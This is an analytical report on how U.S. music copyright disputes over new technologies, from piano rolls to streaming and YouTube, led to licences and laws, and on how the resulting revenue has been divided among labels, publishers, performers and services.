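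Censoring also affects the trend toward faster settlement, because newer technologies have had less time to produce long disputes. By 2026, a dispute over a technology from 1999 could have lasted at most 27 years, and one over a technology from 2005 at most 21, whereas a dispute over records could have lasted 125. The law would therefore seem to settle faster for newer technologies even if its speed had never changed.

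Rosenblatt and Singer treat all six of their cases as closed, but more legal events may follow for the recent technologies. To compare the technologies fairly, a forecaster can ask what the same method would have shown when the older ones were as young as the internet ones are now.

In 1928, records had been a mass medium for 27 years, as long as music files had been in 2026. The last significant legal event by 1928 was the 1909 statute, so the method would have given 8 years. In 1945, radio was 21 years old, the same age as user uploads in 2026. The last significant legal event by 1945 was the Second Circuit's 1940 ruling for the station that played Whiteman's records, so the method would have given 16 years.

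With those two figures in place of 70 and 71, the six durations are 8, 16, 18, 12, 17 and 8 years, in order of the technologies' arrival. Their median is 14 years, and they no longer trend downward.

An observer in 1928 might have declined to call the law settled because recordings still had no copyright. Observers in 2026 can also see unresolved issues in the labels' complaints about AM and FM radio, user uploads and internet providers. Some of the shortening of settlement times may still be real, particularly if Congress no longer has to invent a new kind of right for each technology. But the evidence for it is weak, and I would not use it to predict that the next dispute will end even faster.

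### Licences arrived sooner

Rightsholders can sell licences while the law is still uncertain, so a forecaster who wants to know when payments will start needs a different measure. It runs from the same starting dates to the first licence that covered a large catalogue of mainstream music.

| Technology | First broad licence | Years to licence | Years to legal resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Statutory licence for songs, 1909 | 8 | 70 |
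| Home taping | None | Never | 18 |
| Music files | Apple's iTunes Music Store, 2003 | 4 | 12 |
| On-demand streaming | Rhapsody's deals with all five major labels, 2002 | 1 | 17 |
| User uploads | YouTube's deal with Warner, 2006 | 1 | 8 |

The median is four years if home taping is counted as the longest case. The right-hand column uses the original, shorter durations, so the gap between licence and legal resolution would be wider on the stricter count. This also involves some judgement, because Warner was only one of the major labels, and pressplay and MusicNet offered their owners' recordings from their launch in 2001.

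Radio is missing because it would need separate entries for songs and recordings. ASCAP was licensing songs to stations by the mid-1920s, but AM and FM stations have never needed a licence for recordings.

For records, Congress imposed the licence, so the licence and the law arrived together. Money clearly changed hands before the law settled only in the three internet cases, which involved many of the same companies within a few years of each other. These cases are weak evidence for a general rule that money moves first, but the reasons it did so are not specific to the internet.

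The simplest explanation is that a licence needs only two willing parties, while legal resolution needs an act of Congress or the end of the appeals process. The parties can agree without knowing who would win in court. A service can pay to avoid the risk of ruinous damages, and a label can accept less than it wants to avoid a ruling that it is owed nothing. Rosenblatt and Singer argue that existing law, whatever its gaps, gave rightsholders enough leverage to make YouTube and Spotify negotiate.

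Besides permission, YouTube needed the labels to supply their recordings so that it could use software to recognise songs in users' videos and sell better-targeted advertising. Subscription services needed complete catalogues to be worth paying for. The labels' sales had fallen steeply after Napster launched. They limited their risk by letting Apple sell downloads only to Mac users at first, then agreed to a Windows version within six months. They had less reason to hesitate over Rhapsody because all five major labels had already invested in the company behind it.

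Home taping lacked these conditions. Millions of individuals did the copying, and nobody could practically negotiate with them. The recorder manufacturers were easy to find, but they did not need the labels' catalogues to make their machines useful, and the labels had no court ruling to threaten them with. Only a levy imposed by Congress could have raised much money, and the levy bills failed.

An early licence may go to a company other than the one that started the dispute. Apple's store was a legal alternative to Napster, which had already shut down. The file-sharing service iMesh did settle with the labels in 2004 and reopened the next year, blocking unauthorised songs and selling copies for 99 cents, but it never became very popular.

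An early licence also doesn't mean that everyone gets paid. Streaming services had deals with the labels more than a decade before publishers and songwriters began suing the services over unpaid royalties. For songwriters, how long the law took to settle often mattered more than how soon the labels signed deals.

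## How did licensing regimes emerge?

Rights holders have been paid for the use of music on new technologies in five ways: statutory licences, blanket licences from collecting societies, levies on equipment, direct deals with companies, and a share of advertising revenue from uploads that software identifies as containing their music. These methods have produced nine main arrangements in the United States.

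| Arrangement | What set it off | Rate | Who pays | Who collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song licence for rolls and records, 1909 | Publishers' defeat over piano rolls | 2 cents a copy | Roll and record makers | Publishers, later mostly through an agency |
| Blanket licence for songs on radio, 1920s | Publishers' victory over a radio station | Negotiated, later with a court as backstop | Stations | ASCAP and BMI |
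| Sample clearance, 1990s | Victory over Biz Markie | Negotiated sample by sample | The sampling artist or label | Label and publisher |
| Levy on digital recorders, 1992 | Songwriters' suit over digital tape | 2% of a recorder's price, 3% for blank media | Manufacturers and importers | Copyright Office |
| Digital radio licence for recordings, 1995 | Fear of perfect home copies | Set through a government process | Online, satellite and cable radio | SoundExchange, a nonprofit |
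| On-demand streaming of recordings, 2002 | A 1995 rule requiring labels' consent | Negotiated | Streaming services | Labels |
| Downloads, 2003 | Unauthorised file sharing | Negotiated share of 99 cents | Apple | Labels, which paid publishers |
| Recognised uploads, 2006 | Users' videos on YouTube | Share of advertising | YouTube | Labels and other owners |
| Blanket licence for songs on streaming services, 2018 | Suits over unpaid royalties | Set by the Copyright Royalty Board | Streaming services | The MLC |

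Congress created four of the nine. Private parties negotiated the rest, although the blanket licence for radio ended up under a court's supervision.

### Statutory licences

Before the publishers lost the piano-roll case in 1908, they were already asking Congress for full control over mechanical copies of their songs. *Copyright's Communications Policy* (Wu, 2004) describes a bill from a publishers' conference that would have granted it. The publishers got a right to payment instead, largely because of the Aeolian Company, by far the biggest maker of piano rolls.

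In 1902 Aeolian signed contracts with many of the major publishers for the mechanical rights to their songs, in case a court found that such rights existed. It also agreed to fund the litigation, according to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018). Aeolian's rivals realized that if the publishers won, Aeolian would hold the rights to a large share of the day's popular songs, and they might have nothing to put on their rolls.

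Many opponents of Aeolian's alleged scheme attended congressional hearings in June 1906. The inventor Howlett Davis called the scheme "a complete monopolistic octopus", with Aeolian as the head and the composers as the suckers. Aeolian sent nobody, but Nathan Burkan, then a young lawyer, wrote a pamphlet on its behalf that acknowledged the contracts but denied that there was a monopoly.

The 1908 ruling left both sides exposed. Publishers were earning nothing from a growing business, and the manufacturers knew that Congress might still give publishers the power to shut them out. They reached a compromise during that year's sessions in Congress, which became law in 1909 and works like this:

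1. The composer decides whether anyone may record the song at all.
2. Once the composer has allowed one recording, or knowingly put up with one, anybody else may make their own.
3. Each maker pays two cents per song for every copy.

This made Aeolian's contracts much less valuable, because a company that obtained a song first could no longer keep it from its competitors.

The licence's weakness was its two-cent rate, which Congress wrote into the statute and left unchanged until 1978. Peters notes that consumer prices rose 691% between 1913 and 1978. To keep up, the rate would have had to rise to about 16 cents, more than the 12.7 cents paid for a physical copy or download in 2025. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law Revision Report* (1961) recommended abolishing the licence, but Congress kept it. Wu finds that neither composers nor the music industry has ever made a serious effort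 to get rid of it.

Few people use the statutory licence exactly as Congress wrote it. The Harry Fox Agency, which publishers set up in 1927, issues voluntary licences with simpler paperwork. Record contracts also often capped the mechanical royalties of singers who wrote their own songs. The statute mostly provides a fallback price that the parties bargain around.

Congress created a licence for digital radio in 1995 because digital transmission would let listeners make perfect copies, a danger the Copyright Office had studied in 1991. No new court defeat prompted the licence, as the labels had lost the right to charge radio stations 55 years earlier. Congress set three rules, according to how easily a service might replace a record purchase. AM and FM stations stayed exempt, services that choose the songs got a statutory licence, and services that let the listener choose had to get the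 labels' permission.

To qualify for the statutory licence, a service must limit how many songs by one artist, or from one album, it plays within three hours. The line between interactive and non-interactive services was still disputed. LAUNCHcast built stations around each user's ratings and let users skip or ban songs, and the Second Circuit held in 2009 that it was not interactive. Peters, who helped negotiate the definition for the industry, says many colleagues thought the court had rewritten it.

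The 2018 licence grew out of administrative failure. In 2001 the labels and publishers agreed that the Harry Fox Agency would license songs in bulk to streaming services, but they did not settle the price until 2008. By the mid-2010s the agency and its competitors were matching new recordings to their songwriters separately for each service, though the services had mostly the same recordings. In 2015 the Copyright Office called the system "administratively daunting—if not Sisyphean" for the services, as Rosenblatt and Singer recount. The new law gave the whole job to one body, the MLC. Publishers and songwriters oversee it, and the streaming services pay its running costs on top of the royalties. It opened in early 2021 using the Harry Fox Agency's database.

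Only the 1909 licence clearly fits the idea that copyright owners who lose in court turn to Congress, which then creates a statutory licence. The later licences had other causes.

### Blanket licences and the radio war

According to legend, ASCAP began when Victor Herbert heard a restaurant orchestra play one of his songs and the owner refused to pay. About 170 writers and composers and 22 publishers founded the society in 1914. Members assign it their performance rights, and it sells each venue a blanket licence, typically for a fixed percentage. In 1917 the Supreme Court confirmed that restaurants had to pay.

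ASCAP offered radio stations the same kind of licence, at first free or very cheap. Many refused. In 1923, 54 broadcasters met in a Chicago hotel and formed the National Association of Broadcasters, whose first aim was to exempt radio from the copyright statute. Its bill failed, the courts ruled against the stations, and by 1931 most stations had started to pay.

They also kept fighting. Wu's account of the next decade is a list of failures:

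- A bill in the mid-1930s would have abolished minimum damages, so that ignoring ASCAP cost very little.
- The broadcasters brought an antitrust suit in 1933 and encouraged the Justice Department to bring another, which the government suspended after two weeks of trial.
- They got bills against ASCAP introduced in 35 states and passed in ten, and courts then struck the laws down.

The broadcasters succeeded by creating a substitute for ASCAP's catalogue. In 1939 they founded their own collecting society, BMI. ASCAP had unintentionally helped them by admitting only writers with five hits, which excluded most country and rhythm and blues. For most of 1941, the stations stopped playing ASCAP songs and relied on BMI's catalogue and songs too old for copyright. An ASCAP lawyer later said the boycott had made radio much less valuable to people who enjoyed the best popular music, while some stations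 reported that listeners praised the new songs. Both had a stake in the dispute, but the stations did stay in business.

The Justice Department sued again, and this time ASCAP settled by accepting a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. After cinema owners won their own antitrust case, a stricter decree followed in 1950. It required ASCAP to license everyone who asked, without discrimination and at a reasonable fee. If the two sides could not agree within 60 days, a federal judge would set the fee.

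Wu points out that this is effectively a statutory licence, since the owner cannot refuse and the government has the final say on price. Radio therefore ended up with much the same arrangement as the player piano, although the publishers lost the piano-roll case and won the radio one. This took about 25 years from the Remick ruling, compared with one year for the player piano. A court victory may therefore not give owners lasting control over price. ASCAP won the right to charge, but its success in charging collectively led to the antitrust cases.

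### Levies

A levy on recorders and blank tapes suits copying that nobody can observe, because the manufacturers are few and easy to bill. Even so, the American levy bills of 1982 and a similar proposal in Britain failed.

The 1992 statute succeeded because everyone with the power to block it had already agreed. The labels and manufacturers had made a deal, and the songwriters joined it after suing. Manufacturers had to build in a chip that allowed a copy but not a copy of that copy, and pay 2% of the price of each digital recorder and 3% of the price of blank media. The Copyright Office collects the money. Two-thirds goes to labels and performers, and a third goes to songwriters and publishers. In exchange, manufacturers and home tapers got immunity from lawsuits.

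The levy has raised only nominal sums, far less than its equivalents in Europe, and Peters calls the statute a "dead letter". This is partly because digital tape never caught on and partly because of how the statute was drafted. The levy covered a machine only if its maker marketed it mainly for recording music, so it applied to a CD recorder sold separately for copying music but not to the same recorder built into a computer. In 1999 the labels tried to apply the statute to the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Rio was not a digital audio recording device. Two years later Apple launched the iPod. A levy on a named kind of machine stops raising money when people copy music on another kind, which in this case took less than a decade.

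### Direct deals

Apple's negotiations with the labels over the iTunes store centered on price and copying. The labels feared that selling songs for 99 cents would ruin album sales and that downloads would feed piracy. Apple wanted a price that customers could remember, because it was also selling iPods. The compromise was copy protection that limited how many devices could play a purchased song and how many times a customer could burn it to a CD.

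For iTunes downloads, the labels obtained the mechanical licences and passed them through to Apple with the recordings, as they had done for discs, so Apple did not have to find the songwriters. The labels did not do this for on-demand streaming, so the streaming services ended up owing publishers royalties that they couldn't match to songs.

The 1995 statute required on-demand services to negotiate licences with the labels. Spotify already had the major labels' licences when it launched in Europe in 2008. Direct licensing also allows refusal, and the Beatles, Led Zeppelin, Metallica and AC/DC used their old recording contracts to stay off on-demand services, in some cases until 2015.

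Samples have always been licensed through direct deals. The 1909 licence lets a band record its own version of a song, but not use part of someone else's recording. A producer who wants to use a sample needs the label's permission for the recording and the publisher's for the composition. Either can refuse, and there is no official price. A track that samples several records needs separate permissions for each one.

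### Fingerprints and advertising

YouTube's system, Content ID, made it possible to pay for copies that the owner had not authorised in advance:

1. A label gives YouTube its recordings, and the software turns each one into a fingerprint, a set of numbers that stays roughly the same when the file format changes or there is background noise.
2. The software computes a fingerprint for every video that a user uploads and looks for a match.
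3. If there is a match, the owner can block the video or leave it up and take a share of the advertising.

Warner's 2006 deal relied on the second option and became the model for later deals, including those with owners of other kinds of content.

The safe harbour lets YouTube keep an upload available until the owner objects, so the labels describe YouTube's terms as take it or leave it. YouTube's software identifies only the recording and cannot detect whether the video around it insults the artist.

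Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 directive was meant to correct this by making the site responsible for getting a licence. Rosenblatt and Singer report that rates paid to rights owners rose in deals made around the time of the directive, and that it has led to new deals as far away as India. Their evidence is mostly statements from the international body that represents music publishers, which lobbied on the issue, so it is easier to believe that rates rose than to trust the size of the increase. Still, the evidence suggests that changing the default rule can raise the price even when the technology and the companies stay the same.

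### Licences that never arrived

Looking only at existing licences makes licensing seem inevitable, so a forecaster should also count proposals that failed. Three proposals to pay American rights owners never became law.

Some licensing regimes proposed in the United States have never become law, including a levy on blank cassettes and a royalty for recordings played on AM and FM radio. Supporters have sought the radio royalty since the 1930s. The latest bill was first introduced in 2022, and broadcasters back a rival measure opposing any such charge. The United States is one of the few countries without this royalty, along with Iran, North Korea and Rwanda. China adopted one in 2021.

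The other failure is a levy on file sharing. The law professors Neil Netanel, in 2003, and William Fisher, in 2004, each proposed letting people share music for noncommercial purposes. A charge on things such as internet access and recording equipment would compensate copyright owners in proportion to how often people used their work. No country adopted a full version. The labels had already beaten Napster and were starting to license Apple, so they had little reason to accept a price set by the government. The companies that would have paid included the electronics makers that had stopped the cassette levy.

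The 2006 bill for a blanket licence on streaming failed because the industry's factions could not agree on the details, but most of it became law 12 years later.

By this count, Congress eventually adopted four of seven proposals. The true rate is certainly lower, because few records remain of ideas that attracted no support. The rate would also be lower if each bill were counted separately, since bills for a radio royalty alone have failed many times. The total excludes proposals to make websites block repeat uploads, which failed in 2021, 2022 and 2023, because they would have regulated filtering rather than set up payment.

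In three of the four cases that passed, those of 1909, 1992 and 2018, the organised groups that would pay had agreed to the terms before Congress voted. In the fourth, in 1995, Congress exempted AM and FM stations, which had the most power to stop the bill. The electronics industry fought the cassette levy and broadcasters have fought the radio royalty, and neither proposal has offered terms they would accept. Whether the groups that would pay oppose a proposal is a better guide to what Congress will do than the strength of the owners' case, which most other countries have accepted for radio.

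### Did the courts decide the route?

The simplest theory is that owners who win in court can negotiate and owners who lose must ask Congress for help. The first half holds up, since negotiated licences followed when publishers won against radio, when owners won the early sampling cases, and when the labels won against Napster. This is not very surprising, because an owner who can forbid a use can sell permission for it.

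Copyright owners who lost in court have usually waited a long time for a partial remedy. They lost on piano rolls in 1908, on records played by radio stations in 1940, on home taping in 1984 and on YouTube in 2013. Only the 1908 defeat led quickly to a statutory licence. The 1940 defeat led to one 55 years later, and it covered only digital radio. After 1984, the labels got a levy on digital recorders but nothing on the cassettes that had worried them. After 2013, American owners got nothing from Congress.

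Court rulings also don't explain the two most recent arrangements. Warner signed with YouTube before any court had ruled on the site. Publishers had a clear right to streaming royalties but ended up with a statutory licence anyway, because the 1909 licence was still in force and the dispute was over how to make it work.

### How many owners must agree?

In 1996 the legal scholar Robert Merges offered a different explanation, based on two kinds of legal protection. Under a property rule, nobody may use a work unless the owner agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, anyone may use it at a price set by someone else, as with a statutory licence. Merges studied societies like ASCAP and argued that owners who start with property rights will pool them and sell access on standard terms when separate deals would cost too much. *Intellectual Property Rights and Standard-Setting Organizations* summarises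 this as bargaining from a property rule into a liability rule. If Merges is right, legislatures do not need to impose licences, because owners will create them.

On-demand streaming comes close to a test of the theory that licensing depends on the number of owners. Each time a service plays a track, it needs permission for two works, the recording and the composition. In 2002 five major labels controlled most recordings, and a service could negotiate with each of them. Compositions had far more owners. The Harry Fox Agency represents nearly 50,000 publishers, and a current pop song often has several writers with different publishers. Services licensed recordings through direct deals, and compositions through collective and then statutory licensing. This fits the theory, but the comparison is not clean because compositions had already had a statutory licence since 1909.

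Digital radio is harder for the theory to explain, because Congress imposed a licence even though the same few labels owned the recordings. ASCAP is also an awkward example for Merges. Pooling rights solved the problem of too many owners, but it also created a seller that stations could not avoid, and the price of ASCAP's licence came to depend on the threat that a federal judge would set it.

Legal scholars also disagree about whether parties bargain their way out of statutory terms. Lemley (2012), in *Contracting Around Liability Rules*, replied that they do when the terms are badly set. The Harry Fox Agency's voluntary licences and the caps in singers' contracts are small examples. García's *Super-Statutory Contracting* describes owners who already had a statutory licence but signed private deals for stronger protection. García thinks they partly wanted a sense of control over who used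 their work. If so, a low rate is not the only reason for owners to resist a statutory licence.

### Congress as a broker

Wu sees these disputes as fights between an established way of distributing works and a newer, cheaper one. The older industry accuses the newcomer of piracy, and the newcomer accuses the older industry of trying to stifle a competitor. Both charges can be true. In Wu's view, American copyright law has repeatedly settled such disputes by making the newcomer pay while denying the older industry a veto.

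Wu's explanation of the delay relies on a standard economic account of why lawsuits settle. Suppose that the owners think they have a probability $p_o$ of winning something worth $V$, the newcomer puts the owners' chance at $p_n$, and fighting on would cost them $c_o$ and $c_n$. A deal can suit both only if

$$(p_o - p_n)\,V \le c_o + c_n$$

Suppose $100 million is at stake and each side would spend $10 million on litigation. If the owners put their chance of winning at 70% and the newcomer puts it at 40%, their expected awards differ by $30 million. That is more than the $20 million they would save by settling, so they keep fighting. If a ruling moves the estimates to 60% and 50%, any payment between $50 million and $60 million leaves both better off. A ruling can therefore lead to a settlement whichever side it favours, as long as it brings the two estimates close enough together.

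The idea that the two sides settle on licensing when both fear losing fits 1908 well. The publishers had failed in court and had not got the bill they wanted, while the manufacturers could not be sure that Congress would keep refusing. The idea also fits radio in the 1920s. At a 1925 conference called by the Commerce Department, broadcasters and composers agreed that stations needed music on fair and permanent terms, but each side still hoped to win outright and they could not agree on the terms. And it explains why AM and FM stations have never paid for recordings. The labels lost in 1940 and the 1971 statute confirmed that result, so the stations have had no reason to fear losing and nothing to gain from a compromise.

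Wu's other main example is cable television. Early cable companies picked up broadcast signals and sold them to subscribers without paying. The Supreme Court ruled for the cable companies in 1968 and 1974, and Congress imposed a statutory licence in 1976. In between, federal regulators tried a system closer to private permission, in which a cable company needed local broadcasters' consent to bring distant stations into a large city. A later study found that broadcasters gave this consent only once between 1968 and 1972. When the owner and the user compete for the same audience, the owner may use a right to refuse simply to keep the rival out.

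Rivalry does not always prevent licensing, since the labels licensed Apple and Spotify. The labels were selling recordings to those companies and had no competing service of any size, and their own sales were falling.

The weak point in Wu's account is that it counts so many outcomes as successes. The Justice Department and a court brokered the radio settlement using antitrust law, but Wu treats it as equivalent to one brokered by Congress. A theory that some part of the government will eventually arrange some kind of payment is hard to refute, and it does little to help a forecaster predict when payment will come or how much it will be.

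Events after Merges and Wu wrote are a fairer test of their theories, since each had built his argument around cases like ASCAP. Two trade associations negotiated the terms of the 2018 law and Congress enacted them, much as in 1909, which fits Wu's account well. Merges's account fits less well, because publishers had pooled their rights at the Harry Fox Agency and still needed a statute to make streaming licences work.

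YouTube's Content ID identifies each use of a song and pays the owner, much as a collecting society does, but it is run by the company that uses the music. Owners can join without reaching any agreement with one another. However, they give up the main advantage of a society like ASCAP, which could threaten to withdraw all its members' songs at once.

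## Who captured the value?

A legal right to payment can be worth very little. After 1909, publishers were entitled to two cents for each piano roll, whereas rights owners together now receive about 70% of what a streaming subscriber pays. A ledger with a row for each technology and a column for each group that might have gained makes such outcomes easier to compare.

| Technology | Device makers | Distributors | Labels | Publishers and songwriters | Performers | What listeners paid |
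|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls and records, from 1909 | Gap | Gap | Gap | 2 cents a copy | Nothing by law | Gap |
| AM and FM radio | Gap | Gap | Nothing | Licence fees, total a gap | Nothing | Nothing |
| Home taping | Gap | None needed | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | About $3 for a tape that held two albums |
| Downloads, from 2003 | Gap | Gap | Gap | 12.7 cents a song in 2025 | Set by contract | 99 cents a song |
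| Streaming, mid-2020s | Gap | About 30% | About 42% | About 14% | About 14% | A monthly fee |
| YouTube | Gap | Gap | Part of $8 billion a year | Part of the same sum | Part of the same sum | Nothing, or a monthly fee |

A gap means a reliable figure is missing. The streaming row gives shares of subscription revenue, based on the assumption that performers get 25% of the recording money. Sampling has no row because its fees are private. The device makers' column is all gaps, although they may have made much of the profit.

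### Why inventors often lose

In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, Teece (1986) tried to explain why innovating companies often earn little while customers, imitators and other firms benefit. One of his examples is EMI, a British group that also owned a major record label. EMI developed the CAT scanner and launched it in the United States in 1973, but within eight years it had left the scanner business to its rivals.

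The argument runs like this:

1. An inventor keeps the profit from an invention only if other companies cannot easily copy it.
2. If they can copy it, competition pushes the price down.
3. Customers still need other things to make use of the invention, such as distribution, servicing or, in music, songs. Teece calls these complementary assets.
4. If one of these assets is scarce, whoever controls it can charge a high price, and the profit goes there.

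The catalogue is the obvious complementary asset in music, but it is scarce only if its owner can legally withhold it. The complementary-asset argument is also easy to apply with hindsight, because an analyst can always decide that whatever the winner controlled was essential. A fairer test is to ask, for every technology, what the newcomer needed and whether the owner could refuse to supply it.

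### Rolls, records and radio

Before 1909, Aeolian tried to control the scarce asset, songs, through contracts with publishers. The 1909 statutory licence defeated this attempt by making songs cost every manufacturer the same. By Teece's argument, the profit should then have gone to companies with something their rivals lacked, such as contracts with popular performers.

This is hard to check without sales figures, but publishers' royalties were clearly modest. Manufacturers made at least a million piano rolls in 1902, which would have earned publishers about $20,000 at the later rate of two cents per roll. That rate stayed the same until 1978, so inflation eroded its value.

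Radio is a cleaner test. An AM station that plays a record uses a composition and a recording at the same time, for the same audience, but pays only for the composition. The station needs both, so the difference in payment must come from the law.

In return for supplying recordings for free, the labels got access to radio stations' audiences. They long regarded airplay as promotion for their records, and Rosenblatt and Singer describe radio as by far the most efficient promotion available for a long time. That access is worth less now, since AM and FM radio's share of Americans' audio listening fell from 51% in 2014 to 36% in 2024.

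According to *The Petrillo complications*, a post on Seth's Blog, the exemption costs labels and musicians about $200 million a year. The post gives no source, and it is unclear whether the figure includes royalties that Americans lose abroad because their own country does not pay them.

Even when performers won a royalty, the money could go mostly to other musicians. James Petrillo, the head of the musicians' union, called two recording strikes in the 1940s, which ended with a royalty on records. The labels paid it to the union, and Petrillo spent it on live concerts outside the big cities. Part-time players in small towns benefited more than the musicians on the records.

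### Tape and downloads

The makers of cassette recorders did not need the labels' cooperation, because customers could tape the radio or records they already owned. By the late 1970s, a good 90-minute tape cost about $3 and held two albums. A levy proposed in 1982 would have added about 30% to the price of such a tape, giving labels, publishers and performers roughly 90 cents to share, or 45 cents for each album copied. The electronics industry defeated the proposal.

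The labels still profited from the cassette. Boomboxes and the Sony Walkman created demand for recorded tapes as well as blank ones. The labels' own cassettes began earning more than vinyl in 1984, and CDs overtook them in 1990. This fits Teece's argument quite well, because many companies could make a cassette player but only the label could sell an official copy of a particular album.

Napster's users gained more than the company did, because they got music and it was sued. Apple did better than Napster by selling a device. The first iPod could hold 1,000 songs, which would have cost $990 from the iTunes store. Most of the music on a full iPod therefore presumably came from the owner's CDs or from unauthorised copies, and Apple owed the labels nothing for either.

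Apple had also sold five billion songs through the iTunes Store by June 2008, which at 99 cents each comes to about $5 billion over five years. Apple shared this money with labels and publishers, but it did not have to share its iPod revenue with them.

The labels' desire for copy protection also unintentionally strengthened Apple's position. Protected files from several early licensed services did not play on iPods. eMusic's unprotected files did, but it sold only independent labels' music. Apple's store offered the major labels' catalogues with copy protection that worked on the iPod. The labels could refuse to license Apple, but they had no comparable way to reach iPod owners until the download market dropped copy protection in 2009.

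### A month's streaming subscription

Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, up more than 10% from 2024, according to *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We're Building for Artists* (Hellman, 2026). Hellman, who runs Spotify's music business, says this was almost 70% of the company's revenue, which implies that Spotify kept about $5 billion. Half of the royalties went to independent artists and labels.

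The consultancy MIDiA Research estimates that the streaming service keeps 30% of streaming money, the recording side gets 56%, and the publishing side gets 14%, of which songwriters receive 68% (cited in Relix, *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report*, 2026).

Spotify's own figures imply that publishing received about 24% of its payouts, compared with 20% on MIDiA's estimate. Spotify (2026) reports paying about $5 billion to publishers and songwriters' organisations over two years. Music Week's *Spotify paid out $11 billion to the music industry in 2025* gives total payouts of about $10 billion in 2024 and $11 billion in 2025. Rounding may explain part of the difference between the two shares.

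Suppose a subscriber pays $12 a month, the service pays out 70%, and the performers' contract gives them 25% of the recording money, as DiMA assumes. The two sets of figures divide the $12 as follows:

| Recipient | MIDiA's shares | Spotify's 2024 and 2025 payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming service | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| Labels, distributors and others on the recording side | $5.04 | $4.80 |
| Performers | $1.68 | $1.60 |
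| Songwriters | $1.14 | $1.36 |
| Publishers and collecting societies | $0.54 | $0.64 |

The performers' share is the least certain. A new artist on a 15% contract would be paid from a pool of $1.01 instead of $1.68, while artists who release their own music can keep most of the recording money. The service also divides royalties among everything its subscribers play, so at 1,000 plays a month per subscriber, $1.68 comes to about 17 cents per hundred plays.

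Spotify reports that more than 13,800 artists generated at least $100,000 each in 2025, but that figure counts royalties before labels and others took their share. A performer whose contract pays 25% would receive $25,000 of $100,000 in recording royalties, before the manager's fee.

Streaming fits Teece's argument better than any other technology in the ledger. Competitors can and do copy the product, but an on-demand service cannot operate without the labels' recordings. The labels can legally refuse to license them, and they collect the largest share.

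However, Spotify now has bargaining power too. It accounts for about 30% of the world's recorded music revenue, up from around 15% in 2017, so a label that withdrew its catalogue would lose a lot of income. Universal, the largest music company, has chosen to bargain over both recording and publishing copyrights. Fortune (2025) reported that Universal's multi-year deal with Spotify affects the rates for both, though neither company disclosed the deal's value.

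Spotify is now profitable, after many years of doubt about whether it could be. MMR Magazine (2026) reported an operating profit of $762 million in one quarter, which would be about $3 billion a year at that rate, and more than 300 million paying subscribers. Schlinger (2026), in *Spotify wächst, kommt aber unterm Strich nicht ans Vorjahr heran*, reported that operating profit grew by at least 10% in the third quarter of 2026, but net profit was lower than a year earlier.

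### The labels' shares in Spotify

Besides royalties, the labels obtained Spotify stock as part of their original licensing deals, according to Complete Music Update. Sony had the biggest holding of the major labels, at 5.7%, and independent labels were thought to own about 1% through Merlin, the agency that negotiates for them.

Artists argued that they should share the gains because their recordings had made those deals possible. Warner and Sony promised in 2016 to share the proceeds of any sale, as Music Business Worldwide reported at the time. Universal made a similar commitment in 2018, when Taylor Swift made it a condition of signing with the company.

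An artist's unrecouped balance is the part of the label's advance that royalties have not yet repaid. Suppose an artist with a balance of $50,000 is due $10,000 from the sale of the shares. If the label ignores the balance, the artist gets $10,000. If the label applies the money to the balance, the artist gets no cash and the balance falls to $40,000.

| Label | What it sold | Proceeds | Artists' share | Unrecouped balances |
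|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony, 2018 | Half its stake | $768 million | Gap | Ignored |
| Warner, 2018 | Its whole stake | $504 million | $126 million (25%) | Counted |
| Universal, first half of 2026 | Just under a sixth of its stake | $467 million | About $131 million (28%), estimated | To be ignored |

These figures come mostly from Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026). Universal has not announced what percentage of the proceeds its artists will get. The 28% is inferred from numbers in a takeover bid by the investor Bill Ackman, so it is much less reliable than Warner's 25%. Universal plans to sell half its Spotify stake and use its part of the proceeds to buy back its own shares.

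No total is available for Sony's payments to artists, but its terms were the most generous of the 2018 Spotify share sales. It paid all eligible artists and partner labels regardless of their contract terms, and based the payments on revenue between 2008 and 2018, according to Music Week's *Warner Music Group letter reveals Spotify windfall terms for artists*. Most of Warner's money went to investors. *Warner Music Group Sells 75 Percent Of Spotify Shares For $400 Million* (Nicholson, 2018) reported that Warner's chief executive said $300 million of the first $400 million would go to shareholders.

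Songwriters got nothing from Spotify's stock because the major publishers received no shares, according to *Here's How The Labels Might Share Their Spotify Stock Windfall*, a blog post by Royalty Exchange, a company that sells royalty rights.

Lesser (2018), in *Record Labels Shot the Artists, But They Did Not Share the Equity*, argued that the labels' stakes had probably kept artists' streaming pay too low. Lesser wanted the law to treat artists and labels as partners, which would require labels to share the profits of a sale.

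The incentive to hold down royalties looks weak once a label owns its shares. Suppose a label with 4% of Spotify gives up $1 a year in royalties, which raises Spotify's annual profit by $1. If investors value the company at 25 times its profit, the label's shares gain $1 in value once, while the label loses $1 in royalties every year. Lesser's concern is more plausible for the original deals, in which a label could have accepted stock in place of a higher royalty rate.

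Artists received 25% of the proceeds when Warner sold its Spotify shares, and may receive about 28% of Universal's. Both percentages are close to the 25% of recording revenue that DiMA assumes performers get from streaming, so the labels seem to have split the stock in roughly the same way as royalties, although artists waited years for the money. Warner's artists may have lost more from the early sale than from the percentage they received. Royalty Exchange estimated that Warner and Universal each held about 4% of Spotify before the sales. Warner sold all of its shares for $504 million in 2018, while Ackman estimated in April 2026 that selling Universal's entire holding would raise about $3.1 billion.

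### YouTube and the value gap

YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in a recent 12-month period, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Spotify reports $11B in music industry payouts* (2026). That is more than 70% of Spotify's payout for 2025. The labels still complain of a "value gap", which is what IFPI, their international trade body, calls the difference between royalties from YouTube's ordinary service and those from services like Spotify.

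Rosenblatt and Singer attribute the gap to the rule that an upload stays available until its owner objects. This makes it hard for an owner to refuse YouTube's price, because they may have to keep finding and blocking copies. Rights owners also worry that YouTube's low rates reduce what other services will pay them.

The $8 billion total cannot settle this complaint, which is about the rate for each play. Comparing rates could also mislead, because free viewers bring in much less money than paying subscribers. A fairer comparison would be between YouTube's free service and Spotify's free service, excluding YouTube Music, which pays subscription royalties. The complaint is consistent with Teece's argument, because labels had the same catalogues in both negotiations but less power to withhold them from YouTube.

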